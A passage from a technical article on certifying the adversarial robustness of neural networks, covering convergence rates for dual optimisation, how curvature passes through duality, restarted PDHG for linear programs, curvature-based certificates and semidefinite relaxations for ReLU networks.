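| Lipschitz, with kinks | 1/ε² | GR/√t | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| Smooth | 1/ε | 2LR²/t | 200 | 20,000 |
| Smooth, with acceleration | 1/√ε | 2LR²/t² | 15 | 142 |
| Strongly convex, with kinks | 1/(με) | 2G²/(μ(t + 1)) | 1,999 | 199,999 |
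| Strongly convex and smooth | (L/μ) log(1/ε) | (LR²/2)·e^(−4t/(κ+1)) | 11 | 24 |

Strong convexity alone reduces the number of gradient steps much less than strong convexity with smoothness does. For large κ, acceleration also improves the last row by replacing L/μ with its square root.

All these counts are worst-case guarantees for each kind of function, and a particular function may need far fewer steps. For functions with kinks, Bubeck's lower bounds show that no method that uses only the values and subgradients of F can improve on the order 1/ε² in general when the number of variables is large.

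A proof needs an optimisation gap smaller than d*, the best bound the relaxation allows. For a non-smooth dual, the convergence guarantee requires 10,000 steps when d* is 0.01 and 40,000 when it is 0.005.

### How curvature passes through duality

The dual function inherits its shape from the problem it came from, but with the properties exchanged. Consider minimising a convex function h(x) subject to Ax = b. The dual function is

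g(λ) = min over x of h(x) + λ·(Ax − b).

Let x solve this inner problem for the multipliers λ, and let x′ solve it for λ′. The slopes of h and the linear term λᵀAx cancel at x, so −Aᵀλ is a subgradient of h at x. The constraint value Ax − b is a supergradient of g at λ.

Suppose first that h is strongly convex with constant μ. Its subgradients at x and x′ then differ by at least μ‖x − x′‖, which gives

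‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖Aᵀ(λ − λ′)‖/μ.

A small change in the multipliers thus moves the inner solution only a little. Multiplying by A shows that the gradient of g changes by at most (σ_max²/μ)‖λ − λ′‖, where σ_max is the largest singular value of A, which is the largest factor by which A can stretch a vector. The dual is therefore smooth with constant σ_max²/μ.

Now suppose instead that h is smooth with constant L. For a smooth convex function,

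(∇h(x) − ∇h(x′))·(x − x′) ≥ ‖∇h(x) − ∇h(x′)‖²/L.

Substituting −Aᵀλ and −Aᵀλ′ for the gradients, and writing s and s′ for the supergradients Ax − b and Ax′ − b, turns this into

(s − s′)·(λ − λ′) ≤ −‖Aᵀ(λ − λ′)‖²/L ≤ −(σ_min²/L)‖λ − λ′‖²,

where σ_min is the least by which Aᵀ can stretch a vector. This is strong concavity with constant σ_min²/L, provided σ_min is positive. It is positive exactly when A has full row rank, meaning that no constraint is a combination of the others. If some constraint is redundant, there is a direction u with Aᵀu = 0, and g is flat along it however h curves.

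Both results are forms of a theorem about the convex conjugate, h*(s) = max over x of s·x − h(x), since g(λ) = −h*(−Aᵀλ) − b·λ. *Online Learning* (2019) contains the same formula for inequality constraints. If h is strongly convex with constant μ, then h* is smooth with constant 1/μ, and if h is smooth with constant L, then h* is strongly convex with constant 1/L. Hiriart-Urruty and Lemaréchal proved this in 1993, and *On the Fenchel Duality between Strong Convexity and Lipschitz Continuous Gradient* (Zhou, 2018) gives a proof of a few lines. For example, *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) lists negative entropy on the probability simplex, which is strongly convex, with its conjugate log-sum-exp, a smooth approximation of the maximum.

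It is easy to confuse a strongly convex inner problem with a strongly concave dual, particularly as papers that minimise the negated dual call the latter a "strongly convex dual". Two small problems with the constraint x = 0 separate them. In the first, h(x) = x²/2 and x must stay in the box [−1, 1]. The inner problem is strongly convex, and

g(λ) = −λ²/2 for |λ| ≤ 1,  g(λ) = 1/2 − |λ| otherwise.

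This dual is smooth but not strongly concave, because it is linear for |λ| > 1, where the inner solution stays at an endpoint of the box. The second problem has no box, and h(x) is x²/2 for |x| ≤ 1 and |x| − 1/2 otherwise. This h is smooth but linear for |x| > 1, so the inner problem is not strongly convex, and at λ = 1 it has infinitely many solutions. The dual is still strongly concave, because it equals −λ²/2 for |λ| ≤ 1 and minus infinity elsewhere.

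A strongly convex inner problem guarantees only the step counts for smooth functions, on the order of 1/ε or 1/√ε. A logarithmic step count also requires a strongly concave dual. Adding a quadratic term to the inner objective is usually not enough to get a logarithmic count, because verification problems nearly always keep box constraints in the inner problem.

Strong concavity can also be too weak to help. The dual's condition number κ is (L/μ)(σ_max/σ_min)², so the constraints can make the dual badly conditioned even when h is perfectly conditioned. With L = μ and σ_max/σ_min = 100, κ is 10,000. If the dual's own smoothness constant and R are both 1, the formula for strongly convex and smooth functions gives about 9,800 steps for ε = 0.01, while smoothness alone guarantees that 200 are enough. The formula gives the lower count only at high accuracy. For ε = 10⁻⁶ it gives about 33,000 steps,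 compared with 2,000,000 from smoothness alone.

### The dual of the triangle relaxation is piecewise linear

The triangle relaxation has neither kind of curvature to pass on. It is a linear program, so its objective and all its constraints are linear in the network variables v. Write the objective as q·v, the constraints with multipliers as Cv ≤ d, and let V be the set defined by the constraints that stay in the inner problem, such as the input box. Then

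g(λ) = min over v in V of q·v + λ·(Cv − d).

For fixed λ, the expression is linear in v. If V is bounded, a linear function over it reaches its minimum at one of the corners v₁, …, v_N. Only these corners matter, so

g(λ) = min over k of q·v_k + λ·(Cv_k − d).

Each of the finitely many terms is affine in λ, so their minimum g is concave and piecewise linear. It is not strongly concave because it is linear within each piece. It is also not smooth, unless it has only one piece, because its gradient jumps where two pieces meet. If V is unbounded, g may be minus infinity for some multipliers. In the running example, it was finite only for r = 1 and p = 1 − a. Linear conditions describe the multipliers where g is finite, and g is still piecewise linear over these.

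In the example, the corners are x = −1 and x = 1. They give the lines 1/4 − a and a − 3/4, whose minimum is −1/4 − |a − 1/2|.

The same argument applies to the dual of the original non-convex problem, because the inner minimum for each neuron lies at l, 0 or u, so the value again depends on finitely many points. The standard dual for ReLU networks has no curvature, although some other certificates do, and solvers can add it artificially.

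A piecewise linear function with many small pieces can closely approximate a curved one. For example, the average of |a − i/n| over i = 1, …, n is piecewise linear, but for large n it is almost exactly the parabola (a − 1/2)² + 1/4. Gradient steps behave as they would on the parabola until a is within about 1/n of the solution. A dual with thousands of neurons may resemble this average more than it resembles a function with a single kink. If so, a verifier that needs only moderate accuracy would need fewer steps than in the worst case.

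### Step sizes at a kink

Gradient ascent with a fixed step can fail to reach a maximum that lies at a kink. For example, the function g(a) = −1/4 − |a − 1/2| has slope 1 everywhere to the left of 1/2 and −1 everywhere to the right, so the size of the slope doesn't depend on the distance to the maximum. Starting from a = 0 with a fixed step of 0.2, the ascent goes to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, then alternates between 0.4 and 0.6 forever. The bound rises from −0.75 to −0.35 and stays there, 0.1 below the maximum. The steps of 1/4 in the earlier calculation reached the maximum only because two of them happen to add up to 1/2.

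A smaller step leaves a smaller error, here at most half the step size, but takes more iterations. Shrinking the step in proportion to 1/√t avoids fixing this trade-off in advance. In one dimension, steps of 0.02 cover the distance from 0 to 1/2 in only 25 iterations, whereas the general guarantee for ε = 0.01 is 2,500. With many multipliers, the supergradient can be nearly perpendicular to the direction of the solution, so most of each step makes no progress toward it.

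If d* is known, there is a much better choice. The right-hand side of the inequality for ‖λ⁺ − λ*‖² is smallest when

η = (d* − g(λ))/‖s‖²,

a rule known as the Polyak step after the mathematician Boris Polyak. At a = 0 the gap is 1/2 and the slope is 1, so the step is 1/2 and lands exactly on the kink.

A verifier does not know d*, but any positive bound is enough, so it can use a small positive target τ instead. As long as τ ≤ d* and the bound is still below τ, each step reduces the squared distance to the solution by at least (τ − g(λ))²/‖s‖². If the constant 1/4 in the network were 0.8, for example, the dual would be 0.3 − |a − 1/2|, which is −0.2 at a = 0. With τ = 0.01, the first step moves a to 0.21, where the bound is 0.01, which proves the property.

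If no multipliers can reach the target, the steps are too long. In the original example with a target of 0, a moves from 0 to 3/4, then to 1/4, then back to 3/4, with a bound of −1/2 each time. This bound is worse than the one achieved with a fixed step of 0.2.

### Why linear programs can still converge quickly

Kinks also have an advantage, which is that the function falls away steeply from its maximum. If F is sharp with constant α, its error at distance D is at least αD, and a Polyak step with the true d* reduces D² by at least (α/G)²D². The distance then shrinks by at least a fixed factor with every step, which optimisers call a linear rate. An error of ε takes at most about

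2(G/α)² log(GR/ε)

steps. With G = R = 1 and α = 0.1, that is 922 steps for ε = 0.01 and 1,843 for ε = 0.0001. Without sharpness, the last guarantee was 100 million.

The dual of a linear program is sharp if it has a maximum. Alan Hoffman proved in 1952 that a point's distance to the solutions of a system of linear inequalities is at most a constant H times the amount by which it violates them. The maximisers of g are the multipliers at which every linear piece of g is at least d*. At any other multiplier λ, the largest violation of these inequalities is d* − g(λ), so this gap is at least the distance from λ to the maximisers divided by H.

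*Faster First-Order Primal-Dual Methods for Linear Programming using Restarts and Sharpness* (Applegate, Hinder and colleagues, 2021) uses this without knowing d* by working with the variables and the multipliers together. Its main example is the primal-dual hybrid gradient method (PDHG), which alternates a gradient step on the variables with one on the multipliers. Each step needs only multiplications by the constraint matrix. The verifier then evaluates g at the resulting multipliers to get a valid bound.

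Applegate and colleagues measure progress with the normalised duality gap. At a point z = (x, y) of variables and multipliers, this gap is the largest value of L(x, ŷ) − L(x̂, y) over all permitted (x̂, ŷ) within distance r of z, divided by r. It is zero exactly when z is a solution, and the solver can compute it at any time. They prove that for linear programs the gap is sharp on every bounded region, with a constant α proportional to 1/H, where H is the Hoffman constant of the system that combines the constraints of the original problem, those of its dual, and the condition that the two objectives are equal.

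A linear rate then follows from restarting the method:

1. Start at distance D from the solutions, run PDHG with step size η for t steps, and average the iterates. The gap at the average is at most 4D/(ηt).
2. By sharpness, the distance from the average to the solutions is at most 4D/(αηt).
3. After about 11/(αη) steps, this is less than D/e, where e ≈ 2.72. Restart from the average, and repeat.

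Without restarts, the guarantee at every later step still depends on the distance from the original starting point. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Relationships Among GPU-Accelerated First-Order Methods for Solving Linear Programming*, give this as the reason for restarting a related method, which keeps pulling its iterates towards the starting point.

Applegate and colleagues illustrate the effect on the problem of minimising xy over x and maximising it over y, which has no curvature in either variable alone. With a step size of 0.2, the iterates spiral slowly around the solution (0, 0). Their formulas give the distance from the solution after 50 steps, measured in a slightly stretched norm. The last iterate is at 36% of the starting distance, while the average of all 50 is at 13% because opposite sides of the spiral cancel. Restarting after 25 steps reduces the average's distance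 to 4%.

For general problems of this bilinear kind, let κ now be the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value of the constraint matrix. The last iterate takes on the order of κ² log(1/ε) steps, the average takes κ/ε, and the restarted method takes κ log(1/ε). Applegate and colleagues also prove that no method in a broad class can improve on the restarted method's dependence on κ for every sharp problem.

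A solver does not need the value of α either, because it can restart whenever the duality gap has fallen by a fixed factor. Applegate and colleagues tested this on four large linear programs derived from assignment problems, with a target error of 10⁻⁶. On one of them, restarts halved the number of PDHG iterations from 6,600 to 3,300. On the other three, PDHG without restarts had not reached the target after 500,000 iterations, and with restarts it took 86,820, 153,780 and 447,300, so a method with a linear rate can still need several hundred thousand iterations.

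### How bad the constant can be

The sharpness constant can be tiny even for harmless-looking problems. Consider the dual function

g(λ₁, λ₂) = −|λ₁ + λ₂| − |λ₁ + (1 + δ)λ₂|

with δ = 0.001. Its maximum is 0, at the origin. Moving one unit in the direction of (1, −1) lowers it by only about 0.0007, so α is at most that. With G ≈ 2.83 and R = 1, the guarantee from sharpness for ε = 0.01 is about 180 million steps. The guarantee that ignores sharpness is 80,000.

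The problem arises because the two terms are nearly identical. If δ is exactly 0, every point with λ₁ + λ₂ = 0 is a solution, and α jumps to 2.83. Exact copies of a neuron in a network are therefore harmless in this respect, but near-copies may not be. *Worst-case analysis of restarted primal-dual hybrid gradient on totally unimodular linear programs* (2023) quotes a general bound with the same weakness. The bound on H is the inverse of the smallest singular value among all nonsingular submatrices of the constraint matrix, so a single group of nearly dependent rows can make it too large to be useful.

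Lu and Yang (2025), in *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions*, explain that the exact constant depends on the worst case over all sets of constraints that can hold with equality at the same time. There are usually exponentially many such sets, and even a reasonable estimate of the constant is NP-hard to compute in general. However, if every square submatrix of the constraint matrix has determinant −1, 0 or 1, as in many network-flow problems, the number of steps grows only polynomially. The constraints of a triangle relaxation contain trained weights and fractions such as u/(u − l), so they are not guaranteed to have this structure.

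Progress can be fast even when the constant is bad. In the two-multiplier example, a single Polyak step from (1, 0) leads to about (0.5, −0.5), which is still 0.71 from the solution, but the bound is within 0.0005 of the maximum. Sharpness is weak only in directions where g hardly changes, so being far from the solution in such a direction barely loosens the verifier's bound. *Computational Guarantees for Restarted PDHG for LP based on "Limiting Error Ratios" and LP Sharpness* (2023) describes a family of small linear programs for which H grows without limit while restarted PDHG continues to solve them easily.

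Solvers often go through two stages in practice. *On the Geometry and Refined Rate of Primal-Dual Hybrid Gradient* (2023) shows that PDHG converges sublinearly while it identifies which variables end up at their bounds. It then converges linearly, at a rate that depends on a local constant much better than the global one. Lu and Yang show four linear programs on which PDHG behaves very differently. On one it converges within a few thousand iterations, on two it goes through a long plateau first, and on the fourth it shows no linear rate within 20,000 iterations.

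The early stage matters more for a verifier that stops at the first positive bound. On one test problem in *Level-Set Geometry and the Theoretical Performance of PDHG for Conic Linear Optimization* (2026), a guarantee with a single linear rate described the early iterations less well than a more flexible guarantee that becomes linear only when the required error is small. So although sharpness ensures that first-order methods can eventually solve the triangle relaxation to high accuracy, it gives no useful estimate of how many steps a particular network will need before its bound turns positive.

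## Certificates with a strongly convex inner problem

A network's output is usually hard to minimise because it has many local minima. Adding a quadratic term with enough upward curvature leaves only one. Suppose the output f is differentiable and its second derivative is at least m < 0 in every direction at every input. Then f(x) + (η/2)‖x − x₀‖² is convex for η ≥ −m and strongly convex for η > −m, so gradient descent finds its minimum from any starting point.

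The certificates in this section all depend on a quadratic term in the Lagrangian. This term appears whenever the objective or a constraint is quadratic, and the multipliers set its relative weight. Its curvature makes the dual function easy to evaluate but does not necessarily make the dual strongly concave. Relying on this curvature also restricts the verifier to multipliers that keep the inner problem convex, which can leave a duality gap.

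### The distance to the decision boundary

Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, bound a distance instead of an output. For a correctly classified input x₀, they minimise ½‖x − x₀‖² subject to f(x) = 0, the condition that defines the decision boundary. The dual function has a single multiplier:

g(η) = min over x of ½‖x − x₀‖² + η f(x).

Let m and M be lower and upper bounds on the eigenvalues of the Hessian ∇²f, the matrix of second derivatives, with m < 0 < M. The Hessian of the inner objective is I + η∇²f, and its eigenvalues lie between 1 + ηm and 1 + ηM. Both are non-negative exactly when

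−1/M ≤ η ≤ −1/m,

so the inner problem is convex in the input x for these multipliers. Negative multipliers are useless, because g(η) ≤ η f(x₀) < 0. The useful range therefore runs from 0 to −1/m, and only the lower curvature bound matters.

Inside this range the derivative of g is f(x), where x is the inner solution, and it falls as η grows. If f(x) is positive, the multiplier is too small. Singla and Feizi therefore use bisection, with up to 30 values of η and up to 20 gradient steps for each. Bisection halves the uncertainty about η every time, so it needs a logarithmic number of evaluations even if the dual is not strongly concave. (It is strongly concave if the gradient of f at the inner solutions stays away from zero.)

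The answer is exact if the best multiplier gives an inner solution x with f(x) = 0. The dual value is then ½‖x − x₀‖², and x lies on the boundary, so no boundary point can be closer to x₀. A maximum inside the range always meets this condition, because the derivative of g is zero there. A gap can appear only if g is still rising at η = −1/m.

Take f(x) = 1 − x and x₀ = 0, where the true distance is 1. The inner solution is x = η, so g(η) = η − η²/2, and the best multiplier is η = 1. Suppose, however, that the only available bound on m is m ≥ −4. Then η can be at most 1/4, where g = 7/32, which proves that the distance is at least √(2 · 7/32) ≈ 0.66. Singla and Feizi define their certificate as ‖x − x₀‖, which is 0.25 here. Both are valid lower bounds, and the one from the dual value is always at least as large.

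The usual verification problem, minimising f over a ball of radius ρ, has a similar dual:

g(η) = min over x of f(x) + (η/2)(‖x − x₀‖² − ρ²).

This inner problem is convex for η ≥ −m, and the bound is exact if the inner solution for the best multiplier lies at distance ρ from x₀. This condition is easier to satisfy for small balls, because keeping the solution inside a small ball requires a large multiplier.

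### How the curvature bound grows with depth

The certificate requires a proven bound on curvature. The Hessian of a layered network is a sum with one term per hidden layer. Each term multiplies the second derivatives of that layer's activations by the output's sensitivity to the layer and by the square of the layer's sensitivity to the input. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi bound these sensitivities by multiplying the norms of the weight matrices and the largest slope of the activation function. The bound is tight only if every layer stretches the same direction as much as it can, which rarely happens, and each extra layer adds another factor to the product.

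The table shows the effect on MNIST networks with 1,024 sigmoid neurons per hidden layer. The "measured" column gives the largest curvature at test images, averaged over pairs of classes. The networks in the last three rows were trained with a penalty on the curvature bound, weighted by 0.01. The table also includes CROWN, the bound-propagation method, for comparison.

| Layers | Penalty | Curvature, measured | Curvature, bound | Mean radius, curvature certificate | Mean radius, CROWN |
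|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 7.2 | 72 | 0.485 | 0.284 |
| 3 | No | 19.2 | 3,295 | 0.069 | 0.246 |
| 4 | No | 87.0 | 343,582 | 0.005 | 0.195 |
| 2 | Yes | 2.8 | 5.5 | 1.547 | 0.431 |
| 3 | Yes | 2.0 | 8.7 | 1.241 | 0.396 |
| 4 | Yes | 1.7 | 10.2 | 1.062 | 0.403 |

(In the rows without a penalty, the curvatures come from adversarially trained networks and the radii from normally trained ones.)

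Without the penalty, the curvature bound for a four-layer network is almost 4,000 times the measured curvature, and the certificate is much weaker than CROWN's. With the penalty, the certificate is more than twice as strong at every depth. It therefore suits networks trained for it, much as the greedy dual bound suits networks trained on it.

Exact answers were also more common with a penalty. For networks with two, three and four layers, the distance was provably exact for 2.24%, 0.12% and 0.01% of inputs without a penalty, and for 44.17%, 22.59% and 19.53% with penalties of 0.03 to 0.07. The penalised networks gave exact minima over a ball of radius 0.5 for every input.

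At a radius of 1.58, Singla and Feizi report certified accuracies of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for networks with two, three and four layers. The best competing methods, which trained ReLU networks with other certificates, reached about 45% at each depth. By default, the experiments compare the correct class only with the runner-up, but a full robustness proof must also rule out the other eight classes.

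The method requires differentiable activations such as sigmoid, tanh or softplus. The slope of −ReLU(z) drops from 0 to −1 at a single point, so no finite m exists and the range of useful multipliers shrinks to zero. For two-layer ReLU networks, Singla and Feizi replace the output with a quadratic lower bound, which raises the mean radius from CROWN's 0.501 to 0.592. They don't give a similar construction for deeper ReLU networks.

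### Later curvature certificates

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, tighten the curvature bound by composing it layer by layer. If h applies p after q, the gradient of h changes at a rate of at most

(rate for q's gradient) × (largest slope of p) + (rate for p's gradient) × (largest slope of q)².

Better slope estimates then improve the whole bound. The rule also covers convolutional layers and requires only that the gradient change at a bounded rate, so it allows activations with discontinuous second derivatives.

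They also replace the bisection with a formula. If K bounds the curvature in absolute value, f falls by at most ‖∇f(x₀)‖r + Kr²/2 within distance r, so it stays positive up to

r = (−‖∇f(x₀)‖ + √(‖∇f(x₀)‖² + 2K f(x₀)))/K.

In the example with f(x) = 1 − x and K = 4, this radius is 0.5, between the two earlier values. The best dual value always certifies a radius at least as large, but evaluating the formula takes only one gradient.

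A similar formula gives a radius within which a counterexample must exist. For one CIFAR-10 network with 56.19% accuracy, Entesari and colleagues certified 47.16% of test images at a radius of 36/255 and proved that another 6.45% had counterexamples. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between 47.16% and 49.74%, which is a narrow range for a method that uses no search.

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) go one order further in *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*. They compute the Hessian at the centre of a region and bound how fast it can change, which leaves an error proportional to the cube of the region's size. They tested this inside branch-and-bound on a tanh controller for a quadrotor, with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. At a tolerance of 0.01, the number of subproblems fell from 908,000 to 120,000 and the time from 320 to 109 seconds. At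 0.001, the number of subproblems fell from 1.6 million to 435,000, but the time fell only from 555 to 531 seconds because each subproblem took about 3.6 times as long.

Splitting also makes loose curvature bounds less harmful. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the curvature constants multiply only higher-order error terms, which vanish quickly as the boxes shrink. Splitting works well with a few state variables, but an image has thousands of input dimensions.

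### A penalty on moving the data

*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the quadratic term to bound an average loss. The adversary may change the whole data distribution Q into any distribution P within Wasserstein distance ρ of Q. This distance is the smallest average transport cost of turning Q into P, where the cost of moving a data point from z₀ to z is c(z, z₀), for example ½‖z − z₀‖².

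Let ℓ(z) be the network's loss, and write the problem as minimising the average of −ℓ. For every multiplier γ ≥ 0, weak duality gives

average of −ℓ under P ≥ average over z₀ from Q of [min over z of γc(z, z₀) − ℓ(z)] − γρ.

If the gradient of ℓ changes at a rate of at most L, c is strongly convex with constant 1, and γ > L, then the function in brackets is strongly convex in the perturbed data point z with constant γ − L. In the original form, the adversary maximises ℓ(z) − γc(z, z₀), which is strongly concave. For a single data point, the expression is Singla and Feizi's bound for a ball with f = −ℓ.

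When the dual is minimized over all γ ≥ 0, the distributional problem has no duality gap, even though ℓ is not concave, because the average loss is linear in the distribution P. A gap appears only because the verifier cannot reliably solve the inner problem for γ below L. For each γ above L, the bound is exact at one budget, which is the average transport cost from the data points to their inner solutions.

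This explains why the certificate suits only modest perturbations. With c = ½‖z − z₀‖², setting the gradient of the inner objective to zero gives

z − z₀ = ∇ℓ(z)/γ.

If the loss has slope at most G, no point moves farther than G/γ, which is less than G/L. With G = 1 and L = 10, the certificate can be exact only for typical movements below 0.1. The bound remains valid for larger budgets but loosens as γρ increases.

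Sinha and colleagues tested this on an MNIST network with exponential linear units, a smooth alternative to ReLUs. At their main setting, the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training data. After they halved γ to allow larger perturbations, it was not strongly concave for over 10%. They call their method a heuristic in this regime because gradient ascent can stop at a local maximum and underestimate the loss. They also suggest checking concavity by computing Hessians at the training points, but this check is approximate because the Hessian may differ elsewhere.

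The guarantee also differs from a robustness proof for a single image because it bounds the average loss, and the adversary may use most of the budget on a few inputs. A bound for the population the data came from, unlike one for a fixed test set, needs an additional term for sampling error, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical uses.

### Curvature for ReLU networks

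A ReLU has a kink, but quadratic and linear constraints can describe it exactly. The equation y = ReLU(z) holds if and only if

y² = yz,  y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z.

Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues use this description in *Efficient Neural Network Verification with Exactness Characterization* (2020). They also write the bounds on each activation as a quadratic constraint, (x − x̄)² ≤ ε², where x̄ is the midpoint of its range and ε is half its width. The multipliers of the quadratic constraints give the Lagrangian its curvature.

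For example, let f(x) = 5/4 − ReLU(x) for x in [−1, 1], with a minimum of 1/4 at x = 1. With multiplier 1 for y² − xy = 0 and 1/2 for x² − 1 ≤ 0, the Lagrangian is

5/4 − y + (y² − xy) + ½(x² − 1) = 1/4 + ½(x − y)² + ½(y − 1)².

The squares cannot be negative, so the dual value is 1/4, which is exact. The triangle relaxation is also exact here, but it uses no curvature.

In general, the Lagrangian must be convex in all activations jointly, including the input. Let λ be the multipliers for y² = yz, and ν₀ and ν₁ those for the ranges of the inputs and hidden activations. For one hidden layer with weight matrix W, the Hessian is

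[ 2 diag(λ + ν₁)  −diag(λ)W ]
[ −Wᵀdiag(λ)   2 diag(ν₀) ].

The verifier may use only multipliers for which this matrix is positive semidefinite, meaning it has no negative eigenvalues. The inner problem is then convex, though not always strongly convex. Optimising over all such multipliers is a semidefinite program (a generalisation of a linear program), which general-purpose solvers handle slowly at this size.

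Convexity also means that the verifier does not have to solve the inner problem exactly. A convex function lies on or above its tangent plane at any point, so the minimum over the box of any plane tangent to the Lagrangian is a valid lower bound. Computing this minimum takes one pass through the coordinates. The verifier can therefore stop the inner minimisation early without risking an invalid bound.

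### When the semidefinite bound is exact

Dvijotham and colleagues prove that the duality gap vanishes if the network is linear in a large enough region around a worst-case input. Consider one hidden layer with output f = q·y plus a constant, and let x* be a local minimum over a box of half-width ε. Let sᵢ be the absolute value of neuron i's input at x*, which measures how far the neuron is from changing phase. If every sᵢ is positive, a simple sufficient condition is

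min over j of |∂f/∂xⱼ| / ε ≥ σ_max(W)² · max over i of max(−qᵢ, 0)/(2sᵢ).

The condition is easier to satisfy when gradients are steep, the margins sᵢ are large and the boxes are small. Only neurons with negative output weights make it harder to satisfy, because a negative multiple of a ReLU is concave and a positive multiple is convex. In the example, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1/2.

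The proof constructs the multipliers from x*, setting λᵢ = max(−qᵢ, 0)/sᵢ and giving input j's range the multiplier |∂f/∂xⱼ|/(2ε). These are the values 1 and 1/2 used above. With these and suitable multipliers for the linear constraints, the Lagrangian has zero gradient at x* and equals f(x*) there. The condition makes the Lagrangian convex, so x* minimises it and the dual value is f(x*). For deeper networks, the theorem requires a similar inequality for each layer.

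A verifier can test the condition at a local minimum that an attack has found. If the condition holds, this minimum is global and solves the verification problem without a search.

The running example, f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) + 1/4, fails the condition because its gradient is zero everywhere. No choice of multipliers can prove it either. The point (x, y₁, y₂) = (1, 0, 1) violates y₁ ≥ x by 1, while (−1, 0, 0) satisfies it with 1 to spare. Both points satisfy all the other constraints. On average over the two points, no constraint is violated and f is −1/4. For all permitted multipliers, the average of the Lagrangian over these points is therefore at most −1/4, so its minimum is also at most −1/4. The triangle relaxation has the same limit.

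### The diagonal-dominance shortcut

To avoid a semidefinite solver, Dvijotham and colleagues replace the eigenvalue condition with diagonal dominance, which is stricter but easy to satisfy. A symmetric matrix is diagonally dominant if each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Such a matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

They first split the large Hessian condition into smaller ones for adjacent layers, which loses nothing. They then introduce positive auxiliary numbers δ and choose the range multipliers by the formula

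ν_k = max(0, δ_k − λ_k + ¼ · row sums of |W_kᵀ diag(λ²_{k+1}/δ_{k+1}) W_k|).

With this choice, any λ and δ give a valid convex problem. Only sign constraints remain, and each step takes about as much computation as a few passes through the network. Dvijotham and colleagues call the resulting algorithm PGD-SDP.

The stricter condition makes some multipliers larger than necessary. For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1, 1), (1, 2, −1) and (1, −1, 2) has largest eigenvalue 3, so subtracting it from 3I leaves no negative eigenvalues, but diagonal dominance requires 4I. Larger range multipliers tend to loosen the bound, because their terms ν((x − x̄)² − ε²) are negative inside the range. The exactness theorem still holds for PGD-SDP if the matrices in its conditions are also diagonally dominant.

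Dvijotham and colleagues state that the number of steps is on the order of 1/ε², where ε is now the permitted optimisation error. This is the usual rate for functions with kinks, so the curvature in the activations does not make the step count logarithmic. The rate is not strictly guaranteed for PGD-SDP, which updates the multipliers and the tangent point together, because its objective contains terms such as −ν(x + ε)², with ε again the half-width, that are not jointly concave in ν and x. In their experiments, they ran the Adam optimiser for up to 100,000 steps. The number needed ranged from a few hundred to tens of thousands and was not strongly related to network size.

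The next table gives verified error rates, the percentage of test images that a method could not prove robust. The attack column gives a lower bound on the true error. Perturbations are at most 0.1 per pixel for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10.

| Network | Attack | PGD-SDP | Triangle relaxation | Full semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained to limit gradients | 14.43 | 16.32 | 97 | 18 |
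| MNIST, trained on a linear-programming bound | 18.73 | 18.97 | 22 | 20 |
| MNIST, trained on adversarial examples | 9 | 67 | 78 | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, small, first | 45.3 | 95.5 | 97 | – |
| CIFAR-10, small, second | 49.1 | 57.3 | 57.9 | – |
| CIFAR-10, medium, first | 46.74 | 65.4 | 71.3 | – |
| CIFAR-10, medium, second | 43.1 | 81.7 | 87.2 | – |
| CIFAR-10, medium, third | 43.2 | 85.4 | 91.1 | – |

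On the first two MNIST networks, PGD-SDP comes within 2 percentage points of the attack, which leaves almost no room for improvement. Its small lead over the full semidefinite program may be due to sampling, because the full program ran on only 1,000 images.

On the adversarially trained MNIST network, PGD-SDP took about 130 seconds per image, compared with 8,100 for the full program, but left 67% of images unproved instead of 20%. Most of this loss must come from diagonal dominance or from multipliers that had not converged, rather than from the relaxation itself. The experiment does not separate these two causes. Dvijotham and colleagues had argued that adversarial training makes networks more linear around their inputs, and exactness therefore more likely, but this was not enough to make the shortcut tight for this network.

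On CIFAR-10, PGD-SDP improved on the triangle relaxation by 0.6 to 5.9 points. It took about 100 seconds per image on the small networks (8,300 hidden units) and about 1,000 seconds on the medium ones (47,000 hidden units).

Later work keeps the computation per step low without relying on diagonal dominance. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020) turns the semidefinite condition into an eigenvalue term in the objective. On an adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network, its method reached 88% verified accuracy, compared with 1% for linear programming. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) combines semidefinite bounds with bound propagation.

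## Gradient ascent on the dual of a ReLU network

The dual of a ReLU network has no curvature to speed up gradient ascent, but each step takes little computation. The inner problem splits into one small minimisation per neuron, each with a closed-form solution, so a step takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward pass through the network. The methods in this section all evaluate dual functions of this kind and differ mainly in which multipliers they adjust.

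### The Lagrangian relaxation of 2018

Write y₀ for the network's input x, and number the hidden layers from 1 to n − 1. Hidden layer k computes

z_k = W_k y_{k−1} + b_k,  y_k = ReLU(z_k),

and the output is f = W_n y_{n−1} + b_n. In their 2018 paper, Dvijotham and colleagues give multipliers μ_k to the linear equation and λ_k to the ReLU equation. In minimisation form, the Lagrangian is

f + Σ μ_k·(z_k − W_k y_{k−1} − b_k) + Σ λ_k·(y_k − ReLU(z_k)),

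where the sums run over the hidden layers. The input set X and the ranges of z_k and y_k stay in the inner problem.

Without the two equations, nothing ties y_k to z_k or one layer to the next, so the verifier can minimise over each variable separately. Consider an unstable neuron with multipliers μ and λ and intermediate bounds l and u. It contributes

min over z of μz − λ·ReLU(z) = min(μl, 0, (μ − λ)u),

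min over y of (λ − c)y = min(0, (λ − c)u).

Here c is the neuron's entry in W_{k+1}ᵀμ_{k+1}, where W_{k+1} and μ_{k+1} are the next layer's weights and multipliers. In the last hidden layer, c is minus the neuron's output weight, as if μ_n were −1. The input contributes the minimum of −μ₁ᵀW₁x over X, and the biases contribute b_n − Σ μ_k·b_k. The dual value is the sum of all these terms.

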